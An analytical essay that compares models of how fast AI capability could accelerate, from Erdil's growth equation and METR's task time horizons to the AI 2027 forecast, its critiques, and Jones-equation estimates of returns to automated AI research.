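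Let x be the yearly output that AI systems can generate and f the resources people put into improving them, both as fractions of current gross world product. While the work depends on people,

dx/dt = k f^p.

Once AI can do the work itself, its own output counts as well:

dx/dt = k (x + f)^p

Erdil takes p to be about 1.5, following Roodman. An exponent above 2 seems hard to defend, because if growth was 0.1% a year in AD 1, it would have led to a singularity within a thousand years. The exponent has no units of time, so in principle it could be the same for a civilisation and for a much faster machine, with the constant k accounting for the difference in speed.

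To estimate k, Erdil used rough figures for the whole AI industry. Revenue was about $50 billion in 2021 and $60 billion in 2022, and investment was about $100 billion. Relative to world output, x was therefore rising by 0.0001 a year while f was 0.001. Since 0.001 to the power 1.5 is about 0.00003, k is about 3. The same figure for human civilisation in Roodman's fit is about 0.05, so AI improves about 60 times as fast for the same relative resources.

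Suppose AGI arrives and the whole world economy goes into improving it, so the starting value is 1. The time to the singularity is then 1/((p − 1)k), or about eight months, and world output first doubles after about 70 days. Erdil regards this as an upper limit on speed for an economy of today's size, because the sudden demand would raise the prices of chips and everything else AI research needs. If a tenth of today's output went into AI, the same equation would give about 25 months to the singularity.

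If AGI arrived later, the explosion would be faster, because a larger economy could put more into AI on the first day. After allowing for uncertainty in all these quantities, Erdil got a median of three months from AGI to the singularity, with the middle half of the estimates between one month and a year. Metaculus forecasters at the time expected AGI sooner, when the economy would be smaller. With their dates, the median was a year, and the middle half of the estimates ran from four months to three years.

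Erdil also modelled AI taking over the work gradually, by letting the share of the work that responds to AI's own output rise over time. With p = 1.5, growth becomes hyperbolic when that share passes two-thirds, because two-thirds of 1.5 is 1. In most of these simulations, signs of AGI appeared in the economy a year or two in advance, and growth in the final year before the singularity was typically between 30% and 70%. The length of the warning depends on how the share rises, which Erdil admitted nobody could estimate from the available data.

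The borrowed exponent, p, and the estimate of k are both weak. All the doubts about early economic data apply to p, and k comes from a single year's change in revenue, which is a loose measure of what AI can do. Small errors in these inputs can change the result substantially. If the relevant investment was $50 billion instead of $100 billion, k is almost three times as large, and the eight months become less than three.

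One commenter on the essay said that Erdil had greatly overestimated the cost of developing large models. According to the commenter, OpenAI had mostly trained tiny models to prepare for GPT-3, a large language model, so the final training run accounted for almost all of the computing cost. Erdil, who had taken the higher figure from published estimates, replied that total investment in a field was a better input than the cost of single models anyway, though good data on it did not exist.

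Another commenter raised Amdahl's law, which says that extra processors speed up only the parts of a program that can run in parallel. Erdil agreed that the law applies, but suggested that the fitted k already reflects some such obstacles because it is only one or two orders of magnitude above the value for human civilisation. Researchers can also get around these obstacles by changing the design, as they did when they replaced recurrent networks, which process text one step at a time, with transformers, which process many steps at once. This is a reasonable defence of the present pace, but it gives less support for extending that pace through many further doublings, where the parts that cannot run in parallel would matter more.

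A third objection was that labour makes up only 20–30% of the cost of a modern chip factory, so replacing people would not remove the main bottleneck. Erdil answered that labour's share of costs is a poor measure of how scarce it is. In a standard economic model, labour can account for a quarter of costs however scarce it is, and can still limit output when machines are plentiful. But the same model also limits the gain from unlimited labour if machines remain scarce.

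### Would there be a warning?

Christiano argued in *Takeoff speeds* (2018) that an AI takeoff would be visible in the world economy before it became overwhelming. As a test, he predicted that world output would double over a complete four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19% a year, several times the normal rate. Christiano called this a "slow" takeoff, though it would be faster than anything in economic history.

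His main reason was that before anyone builds an extremely capable AI, someone will probably build one that is slightly worse. That system would already be very valuable, and many people would be trying to build and use it. Economic growth would therefore speed up along a continuous curve, as it has in the past.

Any hyperbola with p no higher than 3 passes his test, but the warning time varies widely. With p = 1.5, the four-year doubling ends almost ten years before the singularity. With p = 2 it ends four years before, and with p = 3 only 16 months before, so a continuous curve can still leave governments with very little time.

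Erdil gave the test only a 50% chance of being met, because in that model the economy can move from ordinary growth onto a much faster hyperbola when AI takes over the work. If the move is quick enough, the slow early part of the new curve never appears in world output, even though the curve itself has no jumps.

Yudkowsky, who debated the question with Christiano in 2021, did not expect such a four-year doubling. He thought that regulation and slow adoption would keep AI's effect on the economy small until AI was so powerful that this no longer mattered. He also doubted that smooth progress in the underlying technology would produce smooth changes in what AI can do, because human brains are built much like chimpanzee brains, yet only humans went to the Moon.

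Christiano responded to the chimpanzee example by arguing that evolution had not been selecting chimpanzees for the ability to develop technology. Once that ability began to matter for survival, it could improve quickly because it had been neglected. But AI companies try to make every generation of systems as useful as they can, so there should be fewer neglected abilities that could produce a jump. This is a good reason to expect what companies can sell to improve without jumps, though it is a weaker reason to expect a warning in world output, because a company could use its best systems for its own research before the rest of the economy had adopted them.

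## Extrapolating AI task lengths with doublings that get shorter

Erdil borrowed a growth exponent from economic history because AI had no comparable record. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, has since compiled one by measuring the length of tasks that AI can complete. A forecast soon built on this record, projecting that task lengths will take less and less time to double.

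### How METR measures a time horizon

Thomas Kwa and colleagues at METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and times the successful attempts. An AI system then tries the same tasks on its own, several times each. Its success rate usually falls as the tasks get longer, and METR fits a curve to the decline:

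log(P/(1 − P)) = a − b log₂ t

P is the chance that the AI succeeds at a task that takes people time t. The constant a reflects the AI's overall ability, and b reflects how quickly its chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the t at which P is one half. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, has a 50% time horizon of about four minutes.

The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long the AI works on them. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that AI systems typically finish several times faster than people. A two-hour horizon also doesn't mean the AI has a 50% chance of success on every two-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of roughly that length it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. METR's test tasks have clear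 instructions and automatic scoring, which most jobs lack.

In March 2025 METR reported that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. It added that the doubling time might have shortened to three to five months in 2024, but only six data points supported this. In January 2026 it published new estimates from a larger suite of 228 tasks (METR 2026). The estimated doubling time for the whole period hardly changed, at 196 days, but the estimate for the period since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. The size of the apparent speed-up therefore depends partly on the choice of tasks.

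By then the test was becoming too easy to measure the best systems well, because only 31 of its 228 tasks took people eight hours or more. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) gave the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In May METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In June METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not put an upper limit on the system's abilities, though the results looked roughly on trend.

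METR published a broader update in November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), with a new suite of much longer tasks. Citing reporting by The Information, Faisal (2026) writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

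### The AI 2027 timelines model

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates AI research during 2027 and reaches superintelligence within about a year. It came with a model of when a "superhuman coder" might arrive, meaning an AI that could do the coding work of an AI company's researchers much faster and more cheaply than they can. Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic supplied the main estimates.

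The simpler of their two methods extended METR's 80% time horizon, the task length at which an AI succeeds four times out of five. It started from 15 minutes, with a first doubling of about 4.5 months. The forecasters gave roughly equal weight, 40–45% each, to an exponential version and a superexponential one, and the small remainder to slower growth. In the exponential version the doubling time stays the same, before any allowance for AI speeding up research. In the superexponential version each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first takes four months, all of them together take

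4 + 3.6 + 3.24 + 2.92 + … = 4/(1 − 0.9) = 40 months.

The total time is always ten times the length of the first doubling. In the growth equation, this is a hyperbola with p of about 1.15. The table uses the model's central value of 4.5 months and counts a year's work as 2,000 hours.

| 80% time horizon | Doublings from 15 minutes | Time with a constant doubling time | Time if each doubling is 10% shorter |
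|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 2 | 9 months | 8.6 months |
| 8 hours | 5 | 23 months | 18 months |
| 1.5 months of work | 10 | 45 months | 29 months |
| 10 years of work | 16.3 | 73 months | 37 months |
| infinite | infinitely many | never | 45 months |

Jurkovic estimated that a superhuman coder would need a horizon of about a month and a half, while Lifland estimated about ten years. This disagreement shifts the predicted date by more than two years if every doubling takes the same time, but by less than eight months if each doubling is shorter than the last. In the model, AI also increasingly speeds up research along the way, so the doublings get shorter in calendar time even in the "exponential" version.

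The main conceptual reason for the superexponential curve was that an AI able to beat people at tasks of every length should have an infinite time horizon. Lifland and Jurkovic objected that METR scores an AI by its absolute success rate, and people also succeed less often at longer tasks. An AI could therefore outperform people at every length yet have a finite horizon. They thought a huge but finite horizon would still lend the curve some support.

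They also argued that long projects need few skills that medium-length ones don't. Going from week-long to year-long tasks might be half as hard as going from hour-long to week-long ones. Each step is about six doublings, and shortening the doubling time by 10% six times roughly halves it. METR's data for 2024 and 2025 also suggested that doublings had already become faster.

### titotal's critique

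In June 2025 a computational physicist who blogs as titotal published a long critique of the model, after checking its code and corresponding with Lifland. Titotal argued that the assumed shape of the curve largely determined the forecast, and that the evidence for that shape was weak.

For a given first doubling time, the starting horizon doesn't affect the date when the horizon becomes infinite. When a Reddit user changed the starting value from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the simulation's most likely arrival date for a superhuman coder was still 2026, although the median moved to 2035. Lifland at first replied that this was a large change in the median. After another critic, Peter Johnson, isolated the superexponential runs, Lifland agreed that the behaviour was probably wrong. The forecasters had chosen the 10% with current AI in mind, and would have thought such a steep curve much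 less likely if AI had been starting from a far shorter horizon.

That flaw has little effect on a forecast that starts at 15 minutes. The fixed value of 10% matters more, because the model included no uncertainty in it. If each doubling is 5% shorter than the last, the 45 months become 90, and if each is 15% shorter, they become 30.

titotal doubted that long tasks would be relatively easy for AI. Language models learn from examples, and there are far more examples of short tasks than of year-long projects. An amateur might get through a week-long programming job with tutorials, but a year-long one usually takes experience. Lifland and Jurkovic had no measurements on this point, and neither did titotal.

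Another of the model's arguments counted against it. Its write-up noted that companies had begun releasing models sooner after training them. GPT-4 was reportedly released seven months after training, and xAI's Grok 3 only one month after. Shorter delays bring release dates closer together, which makes progress look faster than it was. Lifland agreed to remove the argument.

The critique also found errors in a widely shared chart on the *AI 2027* website. The chart showed a smooth superexponential curve through METR's data, but the model had not produced the curve. The caption gave a reduction of 15% per doubling instead of 10%, and the chart put Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 30 minutes instead of 15. Lifland later plotted real simulation runs beside the curve and agreed that it did not represent them.

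The chart misled critics as well as supporters. In August 2025, tdo (2025) posted in *tdko's Shortform* that GPT-5's 80% horizon was 25 minutes. A commenter called this strong evidence against the superexponential model, because the line on the chart reached four hours by the end of the year. But the model's central superexponential curve takes more than 15 months from the start to reach four hours, even before accounting for AI speeding up research. GPT-5's result was therefore much weaker evidence against the model than against the chart, which it counted heavily against.

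The forecasters' preferred method had a similar problem. In the write-up, they fitted an S-curve to scores on RE-Bench, a set of machine learning research tasks, to estimate when AI would match the best human result. But the simulation used dates they had entered by hand. Lifland said the fitted curve had informed those dates and promised to make the difference clear.

Lifland still defended the exercise and the choice to give superexponential growth a substantial probability. Any forecast of advanced AI requires judgement about several important quantities, and publishing a model lets others see and criticise those judgements. A more rigorous version would have taken much longer, and Lifland guessed that its broad conclusions would have been similar. Johnson replied that an assumption that affected the result so much belonged at the front of the write-up. In AXRP's *50*, a podcast episode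 about the scenario, Lifland said that the timelines forecast had mainly explained the team's reasoning and had not supplied the scenario's dates. The errors therefore do less damage to the scenario, but the model was also not independent evidence for it.

An update in mid-2025 added uncertainty to the 10% and let the superexponential phase begin later. In the preferred method, Lifland's median date for a superhuman coder moved to 2030. The group's next model, released in December 2025, put full automation of coding three to five years later than the original did, mostly because it treated AI's contribution to research differently.

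### Can the data tell the curves apart?

In its 2025 paper, METR found that an exponential fitted data from systems released between 2019 and March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola did. It also considers an S-curve a poor choice, because growth has shown no sign of slowing and the early part of an S-curve looks exponential.

This counts against the hyperbola that METR tried, but not necessarily against gentler ones. titotal fitted two accelerating curves to METR's 11 data points. One was the *AI 2027* superexponential with adjusted values, so that each doubling took about 8% less time than the last. The other never reached infinity. They fitted almost equally well, and both fitted better than the curves in the *AI 2027* model. Yet by 2030 the first gives an infinite horizon and the second a horizon of a few months. In February 2026 the statistician Jonas Moss also argued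 that METR's data cannot be used to distinguish between trajectories.

Measurement error makes it harder to tell an exponential from a superexponential. Suppose an exponential and an *AI 2027* superexponential both start with a doubling of 4.5 months. After two years the superexponential is 3.7 times as high, but the top of the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 is 12 times the bottom. Fitting a trend to many systems averages out some of this noise. But the initial doubling time is also uncertain, and a slightly faster exponential can match much of the superexponential's extra growth.

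Systematic errors in METR's estimates of human task times can affect the horizons much more than the doubling time. If METR overestimates every human time by half, all the horizons are too long by half, but the doubling time is unchanged. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) varied METR's treatment of human times and found that doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, while plausible systematic errors changed the horizons by a factor of up to 2.3. The check did not test whether METR recruited stronger people for the harder tasks, which would make those tasks look too short and growth look too slow.

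Doubling the length of a task may also raise its difficulty more at some lengths than at others. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI systems and estimated from the data how difficulty rises with the time a task takes humans. Difficulty barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes and rose fairly steadily elsewhere. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although each is a tenfold increase. A burst of fast growth between 2 and 30 minutes could come from the tasks rather than from faster progress in AI.

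The latest figures do not settle whether the trend is exponential or superexponential. By November 2026, 19 months after *AI 2027* appeared, the central superexponential curve would have a doubling time of about 2.6 months, while the exponential would still have 4.5. The reported doubling time of 3.6 months lies between the two. Because it is an average over some earlier period, it would be longer than the current one if doubling times were still falling.

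There is fairly good evidence that AI task lengths have grown faster since about 2024. A single switch to a faster exponential would explain this as well as a hyperbola does, but only the hyperbola implies that the next doublings will be even shorter.

### Other reasons for a speed-up

One likely cause of such a switch is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to success. It works best when a computer can check the answers, as in programming and mathematics. Epoch AI, a research group, found an acceleration in three measures of AI ability concentrated in those two fields. It found none on WeirdML V2, a machine learning test given in a form that recent reinforcement learning had not targeted. But Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML V2 data from before the change, so it could easily have missed an acceleration.

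Reinforcement learning could temporarily speed up the growth in task lengths. A company that uses 1% of its training compute for reinforcement learning can increase that amount many times over without increasing the total. Once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of the total, it can grow only as fast as the total does. For this reason, *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027. The 3.6-month doubling time in METR's November update shows no sign of a slowdown so far.

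The effect has also been less dramatic than some people expected. ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, had thought a large increase in reinforcement learning might bring the 50% horizon to eight hours by August 2025, but GPT-5 reached a little over two. The doubling time fell from 210 days historically to 185 in 2024 and about 135 in 2025, without any very large jumps.

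If reinforcement learning is the main cause, abilities that are hard to score should have improved less. METR tested some of these in November. It asked AI systems to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The systems were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results show that judgement lags behind coding, but not how fast judgement is improving.

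The gap also appears in data from inside AI companies. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations of METR's trend with task lengths that OpenAI and Google had measured in their own work. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across kinds of work, so the gap does not refute its trend. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the forecasts. This is a more serious problem for anyone extending the trend to real research, but the finding covers only June to October 2026.

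The feedback loop itself could also be causing the speed-up. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR concluded that capabilities were advancing at about twice their earlier rate, and that AI's own research work probably accounted for most of the increase. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the range as 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot easily check how METR separated this cause from the others.

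Johnson had warned about counting this evidence twice. The *AI 2027* model assumed that doublings would get shorter, based partly on the recent speed-up in task-length growth, and separately assumed that AI research would get faster as AI improved. If AI's help with research caused the speed-up, the second assumption already accounts for it. Lifland regarded the two effects as distinct, because longer tasks might become relatively easier even if research never sped up. They may be distinct, but the recent speed-up can't be full evidence for both.

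### What an infinite horizon would mean

An AI's time horizon can go to infinity while its ability improves at a steady rate. Suppose the first doubling of the horizon takes one unit of extra ability, the second takes 0.9 units, the third 0.81 and so on. The infinitely many doublings together take ten units. An AI that gains one unit every four months therefore reaches an infinite horizon after 40 months, as in the *AI 2027* series. Its ability keeps rising at the same rate after that, reaching eleven units four months later.

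Measuring this AI by its ability removes the singularity, whereas switching to logarithms does not, so the infinity depends on the choice of scale. In *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, Gregory Lewis argues that no existing measure of AI capability has units of equal size the way a temperature scale does.

In METR's equation, the horizon becomes infinite when b falls to zero, meaning that longer tasks are no harder for the AI than shorter ones. The AI would have to notice and fix its mistakes, and keep track of a project, well enough that extra length adds no risk of failure. A person who can run a project for one year can often run it for a second year without becoming any smarter. An AI that succeeded 60% of the time at every task length would have an infinite 50% horizon but no 80% horizon. The scale also excludes problems that no person could solve in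 any amount of time, so an infinite horizon would not show that an AI could solve them.

An AI able to complete tasks that take a person a thousand years would still be remarkably capable. titotal first called such an AI a superintelligence, but changed the description to "extremely powerful" after readers pointed out that some existing software contains a thousand person-years of work.

Whether the horizon heads towards infinity depends on how difficulty rises with length beyond the longest measured tasks. Steady gains in ability will make successive doublings shorter if difficulty levels off, and longer if it rises more steeply. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume that the roughly straight relationship in METR's earlier suite, whose longest tasks took about 30 hours, will continue in either direction.

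## More automated researchers on fixed hardware

Extrapolations of AI task lengths don't model the research that makes AI better, but another group of models does. These models assume that AI systems do all of this research and that the stock of chips stays fixed, so progress comes only from better software, such as new training methods, better data and algorithms that need less computing. If progress still accelerates, the result is a software intelligence explosion. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, start with software because a company can put an improved AI system to work on research almost immediately, while better chips usually require years of manufacturing and construction.

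Each software improvement increases the company's capacity for research but also uses up one of the easier discoveries. Economists had an equation for weighing these effects long before AI could do research.

### Jones's equation

Several growth models of the early 1990s made the growth rate of technology proportional to the amount of research. If that were right, growth in industrial countries should have sped up as they employed more researchers, and it did not. Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, proposed a modified model to fit this record. Kremer's general model of population used the same form, which economists now usually write as

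dA/dt = k L^λ A^(1−β).

A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers and k sets the overall pace.

The exponent λ accounts for duplicated effort. At λ = 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. At λ = 0.6, they make progress only about 1.5 times as fast, because some of them work on the same problems or wait for one another. Economists call this effect "stepping on toes".

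The exponent β measures how much harder ideas become to find as technology advances. Dividing the equation by A gives a growth rate of k L^λ / A^β. If β is zero, a fixed group of researchers improves technology by the same percentage every year. If β is positive, the percentage falls as A rises, and the growth exponent p for the fixed group is 1 − β, which is below 1. Steady exponential growth then requires a growing number of researchers, so long-run growth in Jones's model depends on population growth.

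Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, tested this on industries, products and firms. They treated growth as the number of researchers multiplied by research productivity, the growth each researcher contributes. In case after case, the number of researchers had risen substantially while productivity had fallen sharply. Doubling the density of computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

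### Better software, more researchers

When AI systems do the research, better software supplies the extra researchers. Let A be the efficiency with which AI systems run. If a new algorithm halves the computing that each AI researcher needs, the same chips can run twice as many of them, so L is proportional to A. Jones's equation becomes

dA/dt ∝ A^λ × A^(1−β) = A^(1+λ−β).

The growth exponent p is therefore 1 + λ − β. Growth is hyperbolic if λ is larger than β, or equivalently if the returns to research, r = λ/β, are above 1.

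Suppose λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4, so that r is 1.5. When efficiency doubles, there are twice as many AI researchers, but because of duplicated effort, together they work only 2^0.6, or 1.52, times as fast. The next doubling takes 2^0.4, or 1.32, times as much work. Each doubling therefore takes 1.32/1.52, or 0.87, times as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes six months, ten doublings take about 2.9 years, compared with five years at a constant pace, and the singularity comes after 3.9 years.

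The table gives the time for ten doublings, a 1,024-fold gain in efficiency, with other values of λ and β. The first doubling always takes six months.

| λ | β | r | p | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.75 | 0.8 | 1.15 | 10.1 years |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 years |
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 0.93 | 3.7 years |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.87 | 2.9 years |
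| 1.2 | 0.8 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 0.76 | 1.9 years |

The last three rows have the same r, yet their times differ by a factor of almost two. The value of r determines whether progress accelerates, but how sharply it accelerates depends on the difference between λ and β.

The AI workforce could be very large from the start. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about ten trillion tokens, or fragments of words, per day. In one set of tests, AI systems used around 500,000 tokens on a task that would take a human researcher up to a working day. At that rate, OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers. Even if that figure is ten times too high, the workforce would number two million, compared with the thousands of people that leading AI companies employ.

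This calculation assumes that an expert-level AI would need about as much computing power to run as current systems. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson question this assumption in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), published by the research organisation Forethought. The first AI able to do all the research might need thousands of seconds of thinking to match one second of an expert's. Ten million copies would then do the work of only a few thousand people, although efficiency gains would soon reduce the computing power needed. A small initial workforce would slow the first doubling but not change r.

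### Estimating r from past research

Nobody has observed fully automated research over many doublings, but Jones's equation also applies to research by people. Growth is steady when λ times the growth rate of L equals β times the growth rate of A. r is then the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort.

Researchers usually measure efficiency by the computing needed to train a system to a fixed level of performance. OpenAI found that training an image recognition system to a given standard took 44 times less computing in 2019 than in 2012. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that the training needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, has fallen by a factor of 700 in seven years.

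Research effort is harder to measure, and most estimates rely on the number of researchers or papers in a field. Eth and Davidson collected these figures, most of them from Epoch AI:

| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Computer vision | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning, by amount of training data needed | 1.6 |
| Solvers for logical satisfiability problems | 3.5 |
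| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

The last figure is the roughest. It comes from dividing a typical efficiency gain of 28% a year by growth of about 7% a year in American programming jobs and computer science degrees. The 90% range for computer vision, which Eth and Davidson considered the most relevant field in this list, is 0.8 to 2.4.

They thought these figures understate r for modern AI, because the figures mostly leave out both improvements made after the main training run, such as fine-tuning or software that lets a model use tools, and the appearance of abilities that earlier systems lacked. Allowing for these, they put r at roughly 1 to 4.

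They then lowered the range to 0.5–2 for a world with fixed hardware, partly because researchers could no longer run ever larger experiments. Past researchers also had ever larger computers to design for, and each new scale probably offered some easy discoveries that nobody had looked for. Researchers on fixed hardware would no longer get these new discoveries.

Ho and Whitfill (2025) made newer estimates of r for Epoch AI in *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments*. They counted published papers in computer vision, reinforcement learning and language modelling, and compared growth in papers with growth in software efficiency. Their central estimates lie between 1.2 and 1.9, with language models highest. The 90% interval for language models, 1.07 to 3.21, is the only one entirely above 1. The other two, 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71, are consistent with both an explosion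 and a clear failure to accelerate.

Ho and Whitfill also estimated r without counting papers. Between 2022 and 2025, OpenAI's spending on computing grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold, while the training efficiency of language models roughly tripled each year. If computing accounts for two-thirds of the research input and staff for the rest, r is about 0.96. This is half the estimate based on papers about language models, and it is below the threshold rather than above it.

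### The objection from diminishing returns

In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that good ideas become harder to find because researchers pick the easiest improvements first, so the same effort later produces less progress. A self-improving AI would face the same problem, and an intelligence explosion would require rapid growth to continue through a great many rounds of improvement. Bloom and colleagues measured falling research productivity, which is good evidence for his premise.

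The usual reply is that the equation already includes this effect, as β, and that growth can be hyperbolic even when β is well above zero. Eth and Davidson illustrate this with an AI that writes one research paper a month. The first two papers double its efficiency, so the same chips can then run two such AIs, then four after the next doubling, and so on. If each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last, the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows. If each takes 1.5 times as many, the doublings take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months, and infinitely many of them would take only eight months in total. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but r is below 1 only in the first.

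Moore's law is the best-known example of falling research productivity, but its data still imply a high r. Chip density doubled every two years for roughly 40 years, or about 20 times, while the number of researchers required rose 18-fold, or a little over four doublings, which gives an r of nearly 5. Davidson estimates an r of 5 to 7 for computing hardware, though Eth and Davidson think this may be somewhat too high. With r that high, the need for more researchers would only slightly delay an explosion like the one in Yudkowsky's chip series.

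Thorstad's objection is more serious if r starts low or falls as software improves. Returns diminish faster in most other fields than they have in software, so software may be at an early, easy stage. On fixed hardware, r must eventually fall to zero, because there is a limit to what a given set of chips can do.

Eth and Davidson accept that a limit exists but see no reason for it to lie just above human ability. Humans are probably just the first beings on Earth intelligent enough to do science, not the most intelligent beings possible. The first AI able to automate research will also probably use far more computation in training than a human brain uses before adulthood, which suggests that better learning methods exist. These are reasonable arguments that r could stay above 1 for some time, but they do not show that r will be above 1 when automation arrives.

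Progress could also be fast without accelerating. Suppose r is 0.7, λ is 1 and full automation has cut the first doubling to 30 days. The next four doublings take about 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software becomes 32 times as good in ten months before progress looks slow. Eth and Davidson very roughly compare this with a year of recent AI progress from software and hardware combined, except that it would start from systems already able to do all AI research.

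### Are the inputs too crude?

Ho and Whitfill have strong doubts about the data behind r, including their own. A count of papers on language models leaves out useful work from other fields. For example, the transformer, the design behind modern language models, relies on "residual connections", an idea that drew heavily on computer vision. Adding every computer vision paper would make the count too broad, because most of them did nothing for language models. OpenAI's staff numbers also leave out useful work, since the company benefits from university research.

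Leaving out universities probably makes the estimate of r too low. Universities have added researchers and computing more slowly than AI companies, so including them would lower the measured growth rate of research effort. The same progress would then have come from fewer doublings of effort, and the estimate of r would be higher.

An estimate of r can also be too high for a world with fixed hardware if it credits researchers alone with gains that depended on growth in computing power. Computing power grew quickly throughout the period, and some algorithms became valuable only because of it. Chan and colleagues note that the transformer brings large gains in large training runs but relatively small gains in small ones.

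Most estimates of r also use a measure of output that is poorly suited to the feedback loop. They use the compute needed to train AI systems, but the number of AI researchers that fit on a set of chips depends on the compute needed to run them. More efficient training does let a company train a more capable system on the same chips, and modellers often count a more capable researcher as several ordinary ones, but there is little evidence about how many it should count as.

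Ho and Whitfill had only an average rate of software progress for each field, so they assumed that progress had been steady. An average rate can give a usable ratio of λ to β but is little help in estimating either number separately. Their estimates of λ came out above 1, which would mean that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the speed of progress. They call this unrealistic, but hope that the ratio is still about right.

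Jones's equation itself might also fail. Economists developed it for economies in which research and productivity grow by a few percent a year. In a software explosion, the number of researchers might grow a thousandfold in a few years, and no past data show how well the equation works at such speeds.

Ho and Whitfill propose experiments to improve the evidence. For example, a company could give randomly chosen researchers different amounts of computing and measure how much progress each group makes. Until someone does this, the case for r above 1 rests mainly on several rough estimates that fall above 1. These estimates are some evidence, but their errors are partly shared, because most of them count researchers or papers and all of them cover years when computing was growing fast.

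### Ten times the pace in 18 months

Chan and colleagues calculated what Ho and Whitfill's central estimates would imply after full automation. Averaged over the three fields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01. The difference of 0.39 means that each doubling takes 76% as long as the last. Starting from a doubling time of 4.5 months, a recent estimate for training efficiency, they found that the pace of progress would rise tenfold in about a year and a half, after 8.5 doublings.

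The calculation uses a conservative starting point, because it leaves out any immediate jump in speed when millions of AI researchers begin work. But the sharp acceleration depends on the unrealistically high λ. If r stays at 1.39 and λ is 0.6, each doubling takes 89% as long as the last. The pace then takes about three years to rise tenfold, and efficiency has to double 20 times in that period, a gain of about a million times. The gain in the original calculation was less than 400 times. The more software has to improve before the pace rises tenfold, the more likely r is to fall below 1 first.

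Chan and colleagues present their figure as what would happen if r stayed at these levels and nothing else slowed progress. Ho and Whitfill's own correction for limited computing power for experiments would divide every estimate of r by three, putting them all below 1.

### Davidson and Houlden's simulation

A more complete forecast has to combine the initial jump in speed with a value of r that falls as software approaches its limits. Davidson and Houlden did this in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), also from Forethought. They assumed that an AI company replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast, while its computing power stays constant.

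This gives the company 900 times as much thinking, but software progress would speed up by much less. In Davidson and Houlden's version of Jones's equation, 30 times the thinking speed makes progress 5.5 times as fast, and 30 times as many researchers makes it only 2.8 times as fast because of duplicated effort. Together they make it about 15 times as fast. Five AI researchers who were asked directly gave answers that imply a factor of about 10. Davidson and Houlden chose a range of 2 to 32 with a median of 8, partly because weaker AI systems might already have made some of the easier discoveries.

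For r they started with the computer vision estimate and adjusted it in five steps:

| Adjustment | Estimate of r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Epoch AI's estimate for computer vision | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also produces more capable AI | 2.8 |
| Improvements after the main training run | 4 |
| No growth in computing for experiments | 3 |
| No new scales of hardware to explore | 1.7 |
| Steeper diminishing returns by 2030 | 1.2 |

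Davidson and Houlden's final range for r is 0.4 to 3.6, which gives about a 60% chance that progress accelerates at first. Several of the adjustments are guesses, and the result depends heavily on treating greater capability as extra researchers. They also estimated r counting only lower running costs, and got 1 to 2. That estimate leaves out the last three adjustments in the table, which would reduce it to between 0.3 and 0.6 if applied in the same proportions.

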